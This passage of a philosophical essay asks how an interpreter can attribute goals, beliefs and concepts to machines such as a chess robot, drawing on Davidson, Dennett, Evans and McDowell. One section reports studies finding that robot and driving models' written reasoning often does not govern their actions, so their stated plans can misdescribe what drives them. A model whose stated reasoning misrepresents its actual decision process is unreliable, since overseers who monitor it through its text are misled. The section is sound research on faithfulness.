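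She also chose how to describe the moves. If she had written "moves a white piece" each time, every move would have had a probability of 1 under both goals, and she would have learned nothing. Adding detail helps only if the detail is more likely under one goal than the other. If the arm puts the knight down two millimetres left of centre one time in fifty whatever the robot's goal, recording this would multiply both products by 0.02 and leave the ratio at 2,500 to 1.

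Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum observed that people often change goals. A robot might defend for twenty moves and then attack, so that neither goal fits the whole game. The interpreter can allow for changes, but she has to treat them as improbable, or she could explain any game by inventing a new goal for every move. Orseau and colleagues set the probability of a change at step t to 1/(t + 1), so a goal that has lasted for 99 steps has a 1% chance of changing at that point.

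### Can behaviour separate goals from errors?

The probabilities in the table assume that the robot is reasonably good at pursuing whatever goal it has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They mention a common way to allow for mistakes, which is to suppose that an agent chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With V for the value of a move to the robot and β for how reliably it chooses valuable moves, this becomes

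P(move) ∝ e^(βV).

If the robot's reliability, β, is zero, it moves at random, and if β is large, it nearly always finds the best move. A second robot wants to lose, so it values every move at −V instead of V. It also systematically picks moves that defeat its purpose, so its reliability is −β. Since (−β)(−V) = βV, it makes every move with the same probability as the first robot. However many games she watches, an interpreter cannot tell from the moves whether a robot is competent and wants to win or perverse and wants to lose.

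Armstrong and Mindermann prove the much more general result that any goal fits any behaviour. They divide an agent into a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. One can always define a planner that produces exactly the same behaviour whatever goal it receives. Further observation will not help, because they assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

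Simplicity, the natural criterion for choosing among pairs of goal and planner, does not rule out absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it, and find that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| None | Makes exactly these moves, whatever the goal |
| To make exactly these moves | Does whatever the goal rewards most at that moment |
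| To avoid making exactly these moves | Does whatever the goal rewards least at that moment |

The argument is that every pair of goal and planner determines the agent's moves, so a program that specifies the pair needs only a short addition to produce the moves. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the moves. Each absurd pair consists of the moves plus a few extra instructions, so it is almost as simple as a pair can be. A program can turn any sensible pair into its opposite, such as the robot that perversely wants to lose, by reversing two signs.

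Simplicity in this sense depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair takes a single character to write and every other pair takes millions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations they rely on are short to write. This limit seems fair, since anyone designing a language to favour the right answer would already have to know it.

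They also conjecture, and support with examples, that for human beings the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a human planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a bias, so the account would contain many choices that the behaviour does not determine.

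This argument is less convincing for a chess robot. The shortest program that produces its moves may well be close to its actual program, which already searches for good moves and scores them by how much they help White to win. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones. But even a tie is a problem, because the interpreter wanted to use simplicity to choose between the pairs.

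Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that goals can be inferred from behaviour. People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They hope that a few of these, with enough data, will be sufficient. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption, because an interpreter who adopts it assumes in advance that most of what an agent does is fairly sensible.

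A weaker assumption may be enough for chess, namely that more time to think generally brings a player closer to its goal. Suppose an interpreter lets the robot think for a minute per move instead of a second, and it wins more games. Anyone who maintains that the robot wants to lose would then have to say that its planning gets worse the longer it thinks. Games alone can't disprove this, but the assumption rules it out. The assumption can also help identify blunders. If the robot gives up its queen when it has a second to think but not when it has a minute, giving up the queen was probably a mistake.

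The theorem is only about behaviour, so an engineer could also look inside the robot. She might find one part that scores positions and another that searches for the move with the highest score. This would count heavily against the first absurd pair, on which the robot has no goal. It would help less against the reversed pair, on which the robot wants to lose but always does the opposite, because nothing in the circuits marks a high score as good. A robot that picks the highest score and one that reverses all the signs and picks the lowest play identically, and differ only in how they record the scores. One might therefore say that the reversed pair is just a perverse way of describing a robot that wants to win.

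Heyes and Dickinson accept that one can always save an attribution from a failed test by revising some other assumption, for example about what the animal knows, but they worry more about people who do this every time. They note that people can be tempted to give intentional explanations even of sunflowers turning towards the light, and argue that no account of real intentions will be credible until someone can specify when such explanations are unacceptable.

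### Testing whether something is an agent at all

The calculation with Bayes' rule assumed that the robot had *some* goal. Orseau and colleagues try to test that assumption. They compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" does whatever best achieves some goal. If both kinds of description are equally likely at first, the probability that the system is an agent is

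P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the agents under consideration would have behaved in this way, and M_d is the same for devices. The averages give more weight to the descriptions that seemed likelier beforehand.

They take three examples from Dennett. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near this temperature". Their third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. It plays well without searching ahead, so it is purely reactive. But a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Their calculation can thus be used to weigh one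 goal against many mechanical rules, which Bennett had not explained how to do.

The experiments use a triangle that moves in four directions on a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons. A device chooses its next step according to its last step and what is in front of it. Four possible last steps and six kinds of cell in front make 24 situations. With four possible responses to each, a device could follow any of 4²⁴ fixed rules, or about 280 trillion.

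Suppose the triangle is heading right and takes ten more steps that way across empty cells, with the red balloon further along the same row. Each step is the single best one for reaching the balloon. The experimenters' formulas give this behaviour a probability of 1/286 if the triangle is a device and at least 1/44 if it is an agent, so the odds favour an agent by at least 6.5 to 1. But a rolling ball would have moved the same way. The calculation favours an agent because it spreads the prior probability for devices over every rule that a device might follow and gives "keep going" no special weight. If the experimenters had assigned half of that prior probability to "keep going", the odds would have been about 22 to 1 in favour of a device.

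The answer again depends on what the interpreter lists as possible explanations, which now include devices as well as goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that it is relative to an observer, as their subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*, indicates. They also suggest listing every possible program and giving shorter programs more weight. But a program may itself contain a goal and a planner, so any agent can also be described as a device, using a program that is longer by a fixed amount. They propose to reduce this difficulty by counting a program's running time as well as its length. For the triangle, a simpler remedy is to put a wall in its path. If the triangle goes round the wall and continues towards the balloon, "keep going" is no longer a good explanation.

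*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds an intervention of this sort into its definition of agents, which are roughly systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose someone rewires the two-cup robot so that the command for the left cup makes the arm lift the right one. The robot is an agent by this definition if it begins to give the opposite command and finds the ball again, but not if it keeps lifting the empty cup. The paper also provides a procedure for discovering agents from data.

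The definition resembles the belief criterion for animals, since both require behaviour to depend on what it brings about. The direction of the change also matters, as the pigeon shows. It altered its pecking when pecking began to cancel the food, but it kept going back to the behaviour that lost it the food. By this test a thermostat, which was a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, looks more like a plain device. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an ordinary thermostat would keep switching it on whenever the room was cold.

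For trained systems, the answer depends on whether the system is taken to include its training. If the rules of Go changed, AlphaGo's network would keep proposing moves for the old game until it was trained further under the new rules. An interpreter could say that the network together with its training is an agent, but the network alone is not. She should specify which she means before she tests it, for the same reason that she has to fix her descriptions in advance.

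Recent work has not settled on one test. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) offers a practical vocabulary for AI systems already called agents, whether or not they meet any deeper criteria. It returns to a distinction that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings drew in 1995. Their weak notion of agency requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely responses to the environment, and initiative in pursuing goals. Their stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief and intention. The chess robot arguably meets the weak notion, but that would not help decide whether it intends to win or to collect pieces.

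*Intentional policy graphs*, published in 2026, is closer to the interpreter's method. It treats desires as hypotheses that a human observer proposes from some knowledge of the task and then checks against the agent's behaviour. It concentrates on desires that can be described by a set of situations and the actions that would fulfil the desire in them. In one example, from a cooking game, the agent wants to use the service counter while it is holding soup. For the chess robot, the situations might be all positions in which it can safely take an undefended piece, and the actions would be the captures. If the robot rarely makes them, the observer should drop the hypothesis. But she can check only the desires she thinks of. If the robot mainly likes to keep its knights on dark squares, she could test many hypotheses about captures without discovering this.

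## Must the system have words of its own?

The chess robot cannot tell an interpreter whether it likes to keep its knights on dark squares, as a human player could, so the interpreter has to do much more testing to find out. Donald Davidson thought the lack of language was more than a practical problem. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he claimed that a creature can have thoughts only if it can interpret someone else's speech, and in "Rational Animals" (1982) he defended the claim in the case of dogs. If he was right, a robot without language cannot literally be trying to win, though it may be useful to describe it that way.

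Davidson took his main example from Norman Malcolm, who held that dogs do think. A dog chases a neighbour's cat towards an oak tree, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog misses this, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm said that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and most people watching from a window would agree. The example is a good one because there is no cat in the oak, so it is natural to explain the barking by the dog's mistaken belief.

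### Davidson's argument

One can set out Davidson's case in four premises.

1. A creature has one belief only if it has many related ones. To believe that the cat went up a tree, the dog would need some general beliefs about trees, perhaps that they grow, have leaves and burn.
2. Whether a report of a belief is true depends on its wording. The oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, but it seems odd to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight.
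3. A creature has beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be mistaken, so it must have the concept of a belief.
4. A creature can have the concept of a belief only if it communicates with others in a language.

Premises 3 and 4 are enough to show that only language users have beliefs. Premises 1 and 2 don't mention language, and a creature without language could in principle satisfy both if its behavior were complex enough, though Davidson thought only speech was complex enough. The same conclusion applies to intentions, because the dog can intend to reach the cat by scratching at the oak only if it believes something about where the cat is.

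Few of Davidson's critics deny that beliefs come in networks. The dispute is about how large the network has to be, and Davidson did not think the dog needed a fixed list of beliefs about trees. Stephen Stich, in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979), argued that we are comfortable attributing a belief with definite content only to a creature whose related beliefs largely match our own. A dog that digs where it buried a bone is in a state that works very much like a belief. But the dog knows nothing about skeletons and may not be able to tell a real bone from a good imitation, so we hesitate to say it believes there is a *bone* there. This hesitation reflects the limits of the sentences we use to describe beliefs at least as much as it reflects the limits of the dog's mind.

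This is less of a problem for the chess robot than for the dog, because chess is a small subject. Most of what there is to know about knights as chess pieces is how they move, what they attack and that they don't turn into bishops. A robot that checks the shapes of the pieces against its record of the game uses most of this knowledge. It doesn't know what a horse is, but a person doesn't need to know that to play chess either.

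Dennett had answered the point about wording before Davidson made it. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), he suggested that when a dog sees a piece of meat in its dish, there may be no English word for what the dog recognises the meat as. He saw no reason to expect the distinctions in a dog's brain to match those in an English dictionary. On this view, "the cat went up the oak" and "the cat went up the oldest tree in sight" are both imperfect reports of the dog's belief. The first is much better because the dog could find the oak again by its look and smell but has no way of telling how old it is.

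In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez offers a way to work out the content of the dog's belief without relying on language. Roughly, a belief's content is the condition under which the actions it leads to would satisfy the creature's desires. Scratching at the oak would get the dog closer to the cat if the cat were up the oak, so the dog believes the cat is up the oak. This doesn't settle whether the dog thinks of the tree as the oak or as the oldest tree in sight, since they are the same tree. To settle that, an observer has to find out which properties the dog can perceive and respond to, as in the tests with the plastic knight and the wooden blocks.

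### Does a believer have to understand error?

Davidson supported his third premise with an example about surprise. If someone believes he has a coin in his pocket and then finds the pocket empty, he is surprised. Surprise involves noticing a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, and someone who notices this contrast has a belief about a belief. A dog that finds no cat in the oak may stop barking and wander off, but Davidson would say that the dog has changed without noticing any such contrast.

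The argument seems to ask for too much here. Three-year-olds can talk fluently about cats and trees, but many fail the standard test of understanding false beliefs. In the test, a child watches someone hide a toy and leave the room, then sees another person move the toy. When asked where the first person will look for it, many three-year-olds name the new place. Psychologists disagree about what this failure means, but hardly anyone concludes that a child who fails has no beliefs about where the toy is. A defender of Davidson could say that the premise requires only a weaker grasp of error than the test measures. But the weaker the grasp required, the more likely it is that a dog has it too.

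Bennett's *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) proposes a requirement that is easier to observe, which is that a believer be educable. When some kind of evidence has misled it, it must change how it responds to such evidence. If the cat plays the same trick every day and the dog starts to check the maple, the dog meets this requirement. Bennett also reverses Davidson's order of explanation. He starts with creatures that have goals and register facts, builds up to belief, and only then uses beliefs and intentions to explain what it is to mean something by a sound or a gesture. If he is right that language has to be explained this way, thought cannot depend on language.

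Bermúdez agrees with Davidson that thinking about thoughts requires language. He argues that one has to hold a thought in mind to examine it, and that only a sentence allows this. But he denies that having beliefs requires thinking about them. This seems the most sensible division. It also fits Bennett's doubts about saying that an animal wants another to *believe* something. Those doubts applied equally to the robot that left a bishop as bait.

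Davidson supported the fourth premise with an idea he called triangulation. A lone creature's response to a tree is equally a response to the light from the tree and to the pattern on its own retina, and nothing in the response picks out one of these as its object. If two creatures respond to the same tree and also to each other's responses, the tree is the cause their responses share. And if one of them responds to a lion as though it were a gazelle, the other can treat this as a mistake. Kirk Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* argues that triangulation helps only minimally to explain how thoughts and words come to be about objective things.

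Even if triangulation helps, it is not clear why it should need words. Gambit, the chess robot that asks its opponent to undo an invalid change to the board, forms such a triangle with the opponent and the board. Gambit speaks its request, but a silent robot could do the same by not moving until the opponent put the piece back. Davidson accepted that creatures without language can triangulate in this basic way. He thought they still lacked the idea of an objective truth that both parties might get wrong, so the argument again depends on the third premise.

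*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* notes that Davidson always asked about the nature of belief from the standpoint of someone interpreting a wholly unknown speaker. Such an interpreter might never be able to confirm exactly what a creature without language believes. The creature could still have beliefs, unless there is no more to having a belief than what an interpreter could discover. Some readers of Davidson think he meant only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. This is easier to accept than the stronger claim that such a creature cannot think, and it allows an interpreter of the robot to keep attributing intentions to it more or less as before.

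### Approximate contents

If Davidson's third premise fails, the silent robot may have attitudes of some kind, but Stich's difficulty about content remains. A middle position is that the robot's states have content that our sentences only approximate. Davidson himself compared the sentences we use to report beliefs with the numbers we use to report measurements. We can report the same room temperature as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is in the room itself.

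The comparison with temperature scales makes interpretation look slightly easier than it is, because Celsius converts exactly into Fahrenheit, whereas there may be no English sentence that exactly matches what a robot registers. If a robot recognises chess pieces only by their shape, "the robot sees a horse-headed piece on f3" is a better description than "the robot sees that there is a knight on f3", but it suggests that the robot knows about horses. The interpreter can still use the sentence and list which of its usual implications do not hold. The description is a good approximation if the list is short.

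This position does not require sentences inside the robot. Viger (1998), in *Mental Content in a Physical World*, develops such a view for animals in the tradition of Dennett and Gilbert Ryle. On his account, animals embody their hypotheses in all the ways they are disposed to behave, rather than representing them explicitly. The dog's belief that the cat is up the oak would consist in its readiness to bark and wait there, jump if a branch moves, and so on. Viger still thinks that learning words for logical connections, such as "or", lets a creature combine terms it already has into new ones, even if nothing in its inner representations corresponded to those connections before. A silent robot's thoughts might therefore be fewer and simpler than a speaker's.

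### Words without belief

A system can produce speech without believing what it says. Stillings, Weisler and colleagues (1995), in *Cognitive Science*, use two cases to argue against the theory that having a belief is just being disposed to say certain things. In one, a tape recorder plays a loop of the sentence "The queen of England is the richest woman in the world," but believes nothing about the queen. In the other, a prisoner knows who the richest woman in the world is but will not tell the secret police.

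Nothing else the recorder does depends on its sentence, but some robots are built so that their words affect what they do. Roy (2007), in *A Mechanistic Model of Three Facets of Meaning*, describes Ripley, a robot arm with cameras beside its gripper that could hear simple requests. If its human partner put a new object on the table, Ripley looked at it and updated an internal model of the scene. Words and sight both changed this model, which guided the arm. When the partner asked for "the blue one", Ripley picked up a blue cup and held it out. Roy's principle was that a robot told there is a fly next to it should form a belief in the same format as if it had seen the fly.

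Many recent robots produce sentences of their own before they move. They run on vision-language-action models like the one that moved the king from square to square. Such a model usually starts from a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and images, which represents a picture and a written instruction as one sequence of items called tokens. A reasoning model for robots first continues this sequence with words, as an ordinary language model does, writing a passage about the scene and the next step. It then produces numbers that control the motors.

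Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied one of these models, DeepThinkVLA, in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. When told to turn on a stove, it wrote that the stove was on the table, that the arm was near it, and that the immediate goal was to rotate the knob. It then produced ten small movements in one go. Each consisted of seven numbers, which set how far the gripper should move in three directions, how it should turn around three axes, and whether it should open or close. After those ten movements, it took a new picture and wrote a new passage.

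A passage like this looks like exactly what the interpreter of a silent robot was missing. But it is only one of the things that affect the movement. If o is what the model receives (its images and instruction), z is the text it writes and a is the action, then, as Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set it out,

P(a, z | o) = P(z | o) × P(a | z, o).

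The last term contains o as well as z, so the model can still use the picture when it chooses the action, and training may teach it to get the action from the picture and ignore what it has written. If the last term were P(a | z), the picture could affect the arm only through the text. Foutter and colleagues therefore distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrives at the action. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for the mismatch between a written plan and what the robot's movements bring about.

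### Does the text help?

Michał Zawalski and colleagues introduced this kind of written reasoning for robots in 2024. Trinh and colleagues report that in one experiment, success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when a person's feedback was used to rewrite the robot's text once in each attempt. This large increase suggests that the robot's movements depended on the text.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a more elaborate system with two models. If someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, one model might look up the weather forecast and issue an instruction such as to pack the rain jacket. The other breaks this down into smaller steps, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and may even write "move the gripper to the left" before the gripper moves. In a sample from a different task, once the hand has closed on a tennis ball, the second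 model's stated next step changes from picking up the ball to putting it in a white bag.

Google DeepMind compared the second model with and without this written thinking on tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour, and found that the thinking improved performance sizably. The researchers alternated between the versions on the same robots, so a change in lighting or a worn gripper should not explain the difference. They think the text helps by splitting a difficult problem in two, since the model can use its knowledge of language to turn "sort the clothes" into a short command, which is then easy to turn into movement.

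Switching the text off removes both the words and their meaning, so this kind of comparison can't show which of them helped. Finding out requires keeping some text in place and changing its meaning.

### Changing the words and watching the arm

Trinh and colleagues simulated ten tasks at the same table and used a program to replace each object's name with the name of another object, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied the program to the person's instruction, to the robot's own text, or to both, and ran 600 attempts under each condition.

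| Instruction | Robot's text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong names | 76.5% |
| Wrong names | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong names | Text the model writes when given the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The most important comparison is between the last two rows, where the robot received the same wrong instruction and only its text differed. Success was 47.8 percentage points higher with the correct text, with gains on all ten tasks. The table in front of the robot and everything on it were compatible with every task, so the robot could not have worked out which one to do from the picture. Before the test, the researchers predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. It fell 38 points short, so the text affects the robot's behavior less than they expected.

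They also looked at recordings of five attempts at a single task in which only the robot's text was wrong. Three succeeded anyway, and in the other two the arm reached for the object named in the altered text. Five recordings are very few, but the two failures are what one would expect if the meaning of the words mattered, since a robot that was merely confused would have failed in some other way.

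Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, got a very different result from the same model. They ran 100 simulated attempts with the model's own text, then repeated them with the text altered, replaced or removed. The robot succeeded 86% of the time with the model's own text, 89% with correct text and 87% when the claims about which object was which were inverted. It succeeded 91% of the time when the stated action was changed, for example from "grasp" to "release", 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of these differences was statistically significant, although a test of 100 attempts could fail to detect an effect of up to about 10 points.

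They then compared the model's stated intentions with the movement of its gripper. Of the passages that stated an intention to grasp or release something, 9.0% were followed by a gripper movement in the stated direction, 14.9% by one in the opposite direction, and 76.1% by a movement of no more than two millimetres. Some of this lack of movement is reasonable, because a robot that writes "grasp the bowl" while its arm is still half a metre away has no reason to close its gripper during the next ten small movements. But this doesn't explain the movements in the wrong direction. When the stated intention was to release something, the gripper closed on 23.7% of occasions and opened on 8.7%.

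The difference between the two studies probably has a lot to do with the tasks, since wrong words matter less when the scene leaves little choice about what to do. In an earlier measurement by Trinh and colleagues, wrong names in the robot's text caused a loss of 19.3 points at the table where only language could settle the task, but between 3.2 and 6.2 points on three other sets of tasks, where the scene left much less for language to settle. Some conflict remains, because those four losses average about 8 points, while Karnik and colleagues' figures for inverted object names make a loss of more than 5 points unlikely. The two studies also used different scenes and edits, which may account for the rest.

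Neither result supports the natural assumption that a robot makes a plan in words and then carries it out. The names of objects can matter when the robot has no other way to tell what it should do. The verbs seem to matter much less, though they are what mostly interests an interpreter who wants to know what a robot intends.

### Agreement is not control

Self-driving cars give a clearer demonstration, because a model's planned path is easy to measure. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) first checked how often a model's text agreed with its driving, for example whether the car slowed down when the text called for it. The model ORION did best, with agreement of at least 74% in every kind of scene. It would have scored very well on the interpreter's ordinary test, since its text and driving made sense together.

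The researchers then took a passage that ORION had written while braking and substituted it for the model's text at every step of a drive along an empty road. The model usually planned to cover less ground over the next three seconds. It did the same when they put the passage's words in random order, and the effect nearly doubled when they replaced the passage with the word "depicts" repeated over and over.

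| Inserted text | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Passage written while braking | 81.9% | −0.437 m |
| The same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.429 m |
| "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.846 m |

The driving system ORION braked more than usual when a passage calling for acceleration was inserted into its text. The text affects the driving, but not through its English meaning. The text and the driving presumably matched at other times because both depended on the same camera images.

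Another model, Alpamayo 1.5, acted in line with its own text less often, partly because it slowed down early and its text kept calling for braking after the car had almost stopped. But the text still affected its driving. Inserted text about a pedestrian or a car ahead made it plan a shorter path, and text calling for acceleration made it plan a longer one. In one simulated drive, text about a non-existent car left it 20.1 metres behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds. On another route, it stopped for imaginary speed bumps and animals and failed to finish in any of four attempts, but it finished every time when the researchers inserted text telling it to accelerate. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text by the same procedure, and its planned path did not change.

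The simulated streets were unlike anything Alpamayo had trained on, which probably made it rely less on its cameras than usual, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits. Karnik and colleagues tested the same model on reconstructions of real drives, using a second network to steer its text towards accurate statements without changing the driving model. The share of correct passages rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and the collision rate on 300 difficult drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The same method raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about what it was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate over 1,509 attempts barely changed (78.9% before and 78.3% after).

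Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, are more pessimistic about all four driving models they tested, which include both ORION and Alpamayo 1.5. Their method deals with an obvious worry, that a model may react to any change in its text. For each scene they measure how far the planned path moves when they change the meaning, for instance by rewriting "nudge left" as "nudge right", and subtract how far it moves when they only rephrase the text:

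Δ = d(changed meaning) − d(paraphrase).

They found that changes in meaning move the path much less than blanking out the cameras does. This is a severe standard, because a human driver who changed her mind about which lane to use would also stray less than one who shut her eyes, and nobody would conclude that her decisions had no effect on her driving. But the result does show that these models steer mainly by camera input, whatever they write about it.

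How closely a model follows its text may depend on its training. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, an earlier version of Alpamayo showed effects three to five times weaker than a later one. The later version had extra training meant to bring text and action together, but it also had more data and a stronger underlying model. Rewarding agreement between text and action may only produce better rationalisations. Foutter and colleagues prove that a model whose text governs its actions will always produce text consistent with them, but that the reverse does not hold, because a model can write a consistent account and still compute its action by another route.

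### What a robot's own words can settle

If the chess robot in Moscow had been one of these models, and had written "grasp the black piece" just before it closed on the boy's finger, the sentence would have matched the most charitable description of the grip. But it would have been little evidence of what the robot intended until someone found out whether the gripper would have opened if the sentence had been "release". Davidson required that a person's reason for acting also cause the action, and an interpreter should apply the same test to a robot's text.

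She also has to avoid reading the text as English just because it looks like it. Robert Cummins said that the marks on the mislabelled adding machine mean, in that machine, whatever makes sense of what it does. By that standard, the word "depicts" in ORION's text comes closer to meaning "slow down" than many sentences about braking do, and most likely the text has no systematic meaning for ORION's driving. The text is another output, and any interpretation of it has to be justified in the same way as an interpretation of the fifteen unknown marks.

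When the text does pass, it can settle questions that movement alone could not. A silent robot that puts its knight on f3 also puts it on the twenty-second square, and both descriptions fit every position of the board. If the robot writes "f3" before it moves, the interpreter can replace this with "the twenty-second square". If the arm still goes to f3, both descriptions still fit. If it goes to the wrong square, but reaches f3 when the text is "the third square up in the f column", she has some reason to say that the robot picks out squares by row and column.

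Text can also suggest descriptions that she would never have thought of. If a robot wrote "keep the knight on a dark square" before every knight move, it would give her a hypothesis that none of her experiments with captures had suggested. She would still have to test it by changing "dark" to "light" and watching where the knight went.

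## What do sentence-like descriptions leave out of perception and skill?

When the interpreter writes that there is a knight on f3, she leaves out the grain of the wood, the light on the piece and exactly where on the square it stands. One can measure how much she leaves out in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so naming what is on every square takes at most

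64 × log₂ 13 ≈ 237 bits.

A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, takes 640 × 480 × 24 ≈ 7.4 million bits, about 31,000 times as many.

Most of the difference is detail that doesn't affect which moves are legal, such as the grain of the wood and the light on the pieces. A robot that only had to choose moves could ignore nearly everything in the image. It would also need a few bits that no single image contains, such as whose turn it is and whether a king has already moved and so lost the right to castle.

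The robot arm needs more information from the image than the chess program does. Suppose the pieces are 20 mm wide and the gripper's jaws open to 25 mm, which leaves 2.5 mm on each side when the arm aims at the centre of a piece. If the knight is 3 mm off centre in its square and the arm aims at the middle of the square, one jaw comes down on the knight. A robot that regularly picks up off-centre pieces cleanly must be using information about where they stand within their squares. The sentence "White's knight goes from g1 to f3" leaves that information out, since it is the same wherever on g1 the knight was standing.

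The interpreter could give the pieces' exact positions in a longer sentence, but a sentence about millimetres may credit the robot with a way of thinking about position that it doesn't have. This is the real difficulty, since she can make the sentence as long as she needs. On squares 31 mm wide, giving a piece's position to the nearest millimetre means choosing among 31 × 31 = 961 points, which takes about 10 bits. For the 32 pieces at the start of a game this adds about 317 bits, so the squares and the exact positions together need fewer than 600 bits. With enough numbers, she could describe the whole image pixel by pixel.

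### More shades than concepts

The philosopher Gareth Evans raised a similar difficulty about people in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone looking at a paint chart can see differences between dozens of blues, but may have only a few concepts for them, such as navy and turquoise. Evans doubted that we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. Philosophers who agree with him say that perception has nonconceptual content, meaning that a perceiver can see the world as being a certain way without having the concepts needed to describe it that way.

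Evans held that having a concept requires being able to combine it freely with others, a requirement he called the Generality Constraint. A person who can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is bald can also think that Ann is bald and that Bob is tall. A chess robot comes close to meeting the constraint for pieces and squares, since a robot that can deal with a knight on f3 and a bishop on c4 can usually deal with a bishop on f3. It may not meet the constraint for a knight's 3 mm offset. Perhaps the robot uses the offset only to steer its gripper, and can't straighten the knight or tell which of two knights is further off centre. If so, the robot can't combine the offset with anything else, and by Evans's standard it has no concept of it.

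In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke proposes describing such content precisely by specifying, point by point, how an experience presents the space around the perceiver, with distances and directions from the perceiver's body. The experience is accurate if the real surroundings match. The perceiver doesn't need the concepts of distance and angle used in the specification. So the interpreter may write "the knight stands 3 mm left of centre" about a robot that has no concept of a millimetre, as long as she means only that the knight must be there for the robot's perception to be accurate.

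Even exact coordinates can leave something out. Peacocke discusses Ernst Mach's example of a tile that one can see as either a square or a diamond. The corners are in the same places both times, but one notices different symmetries. Suppose a robot finds the chessboard by looking for lines parallel to the edges of its image. If someone turns the board by 45 degrees, the robot may fail to find any squares, even though every corner is clear in the image. To predict this, the interpreter has to know which features of the layout the robot picks out, and a list of coordinates doesn't include that information.

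### "That shade" and "that position"

John McDowell replied to Evans in *Mind and World* (1994) that people do have a concept for each shade they can see. Someone with no word for a particular blue can look at a colour chart and think "that shade". For this to count as having a concept, McDowell says, the person must still be able to recognise the shade for at least a short time after the experience ends. He wanted perception to give us reasons for our beliefs, and he thought only something with conceptual content could be a reason.

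Sean Kelly objected in 2001 that people can often tell two very similar shades apart side by side, yet a moment later can't say which one they are looking at. They see a difference that they have no lasting ability to recognise. Another objection is that seeing a shade explains how a person can think "that shade", so it would be odd if seeing it depended on having the thought.

McDowell's reply can apply to the silent chess robot even though it has no word like "that", because his condition is about an ability, which the interpreter can test for without words. She sets the knight 3 mm left of centre, lets the robot look, and covers the lens before the arm arrives. A robot that steers by comparing the gripper with the knight in each new image, and stores nothing, will stop or miss, but one that measured the offset once and stored it will still grip the knight.

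Storing a number for a few seconds seems too little for a concept. When something passes an automatic door, the door stores that fact for a few seconds, and nobody credits it with the concept of a person. The interpreter can make the test harder by replacing the knight with a bishop for the robot to place. If the robot also puts the bishop 3 mm left of centre, and can repeat this on other squares, it can apply one offset to many things, which is roughly what Evans required. It then has something that works like the thought "that position".

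A robot that fails this test can still pick up knights. McDowell held that animals without concepts are sensitive to features of their surroundings but do not have experience in the sense that we do, and he would presumably place the robot at or below their level. A follower of Evans could say that the robot's perception has nonconceptual content. Both would make the same predictions about the arm, so the interpreter can write her transcript without settling their dispute.

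However, she can't use McDowell's solution in her own sentences. If she writes "the knight stands in that position" on Monday and again on Tuesday, the words may refer to two different positions, and someone who reads the transcript later won't know what either was. She would have to attach a photograph, and readers would then learn the position mostly from the photograph rather than from her sentence.

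### Losing information on purpose

Fred Dretske regarded the loss of detail as an achievement. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he says that a signal carries a piece of information in digital form if it carries no more specific information about the same thing. The entry "knight on f3" in a list of pieces carries the knight's position in digital form, while a photograph carries it in analog form, because it also shows where on the square the knight stands and which way it faces. Dretske thought that perception delivers information in analog form, and that recognising something involves extracting one piece and discarding the rest.

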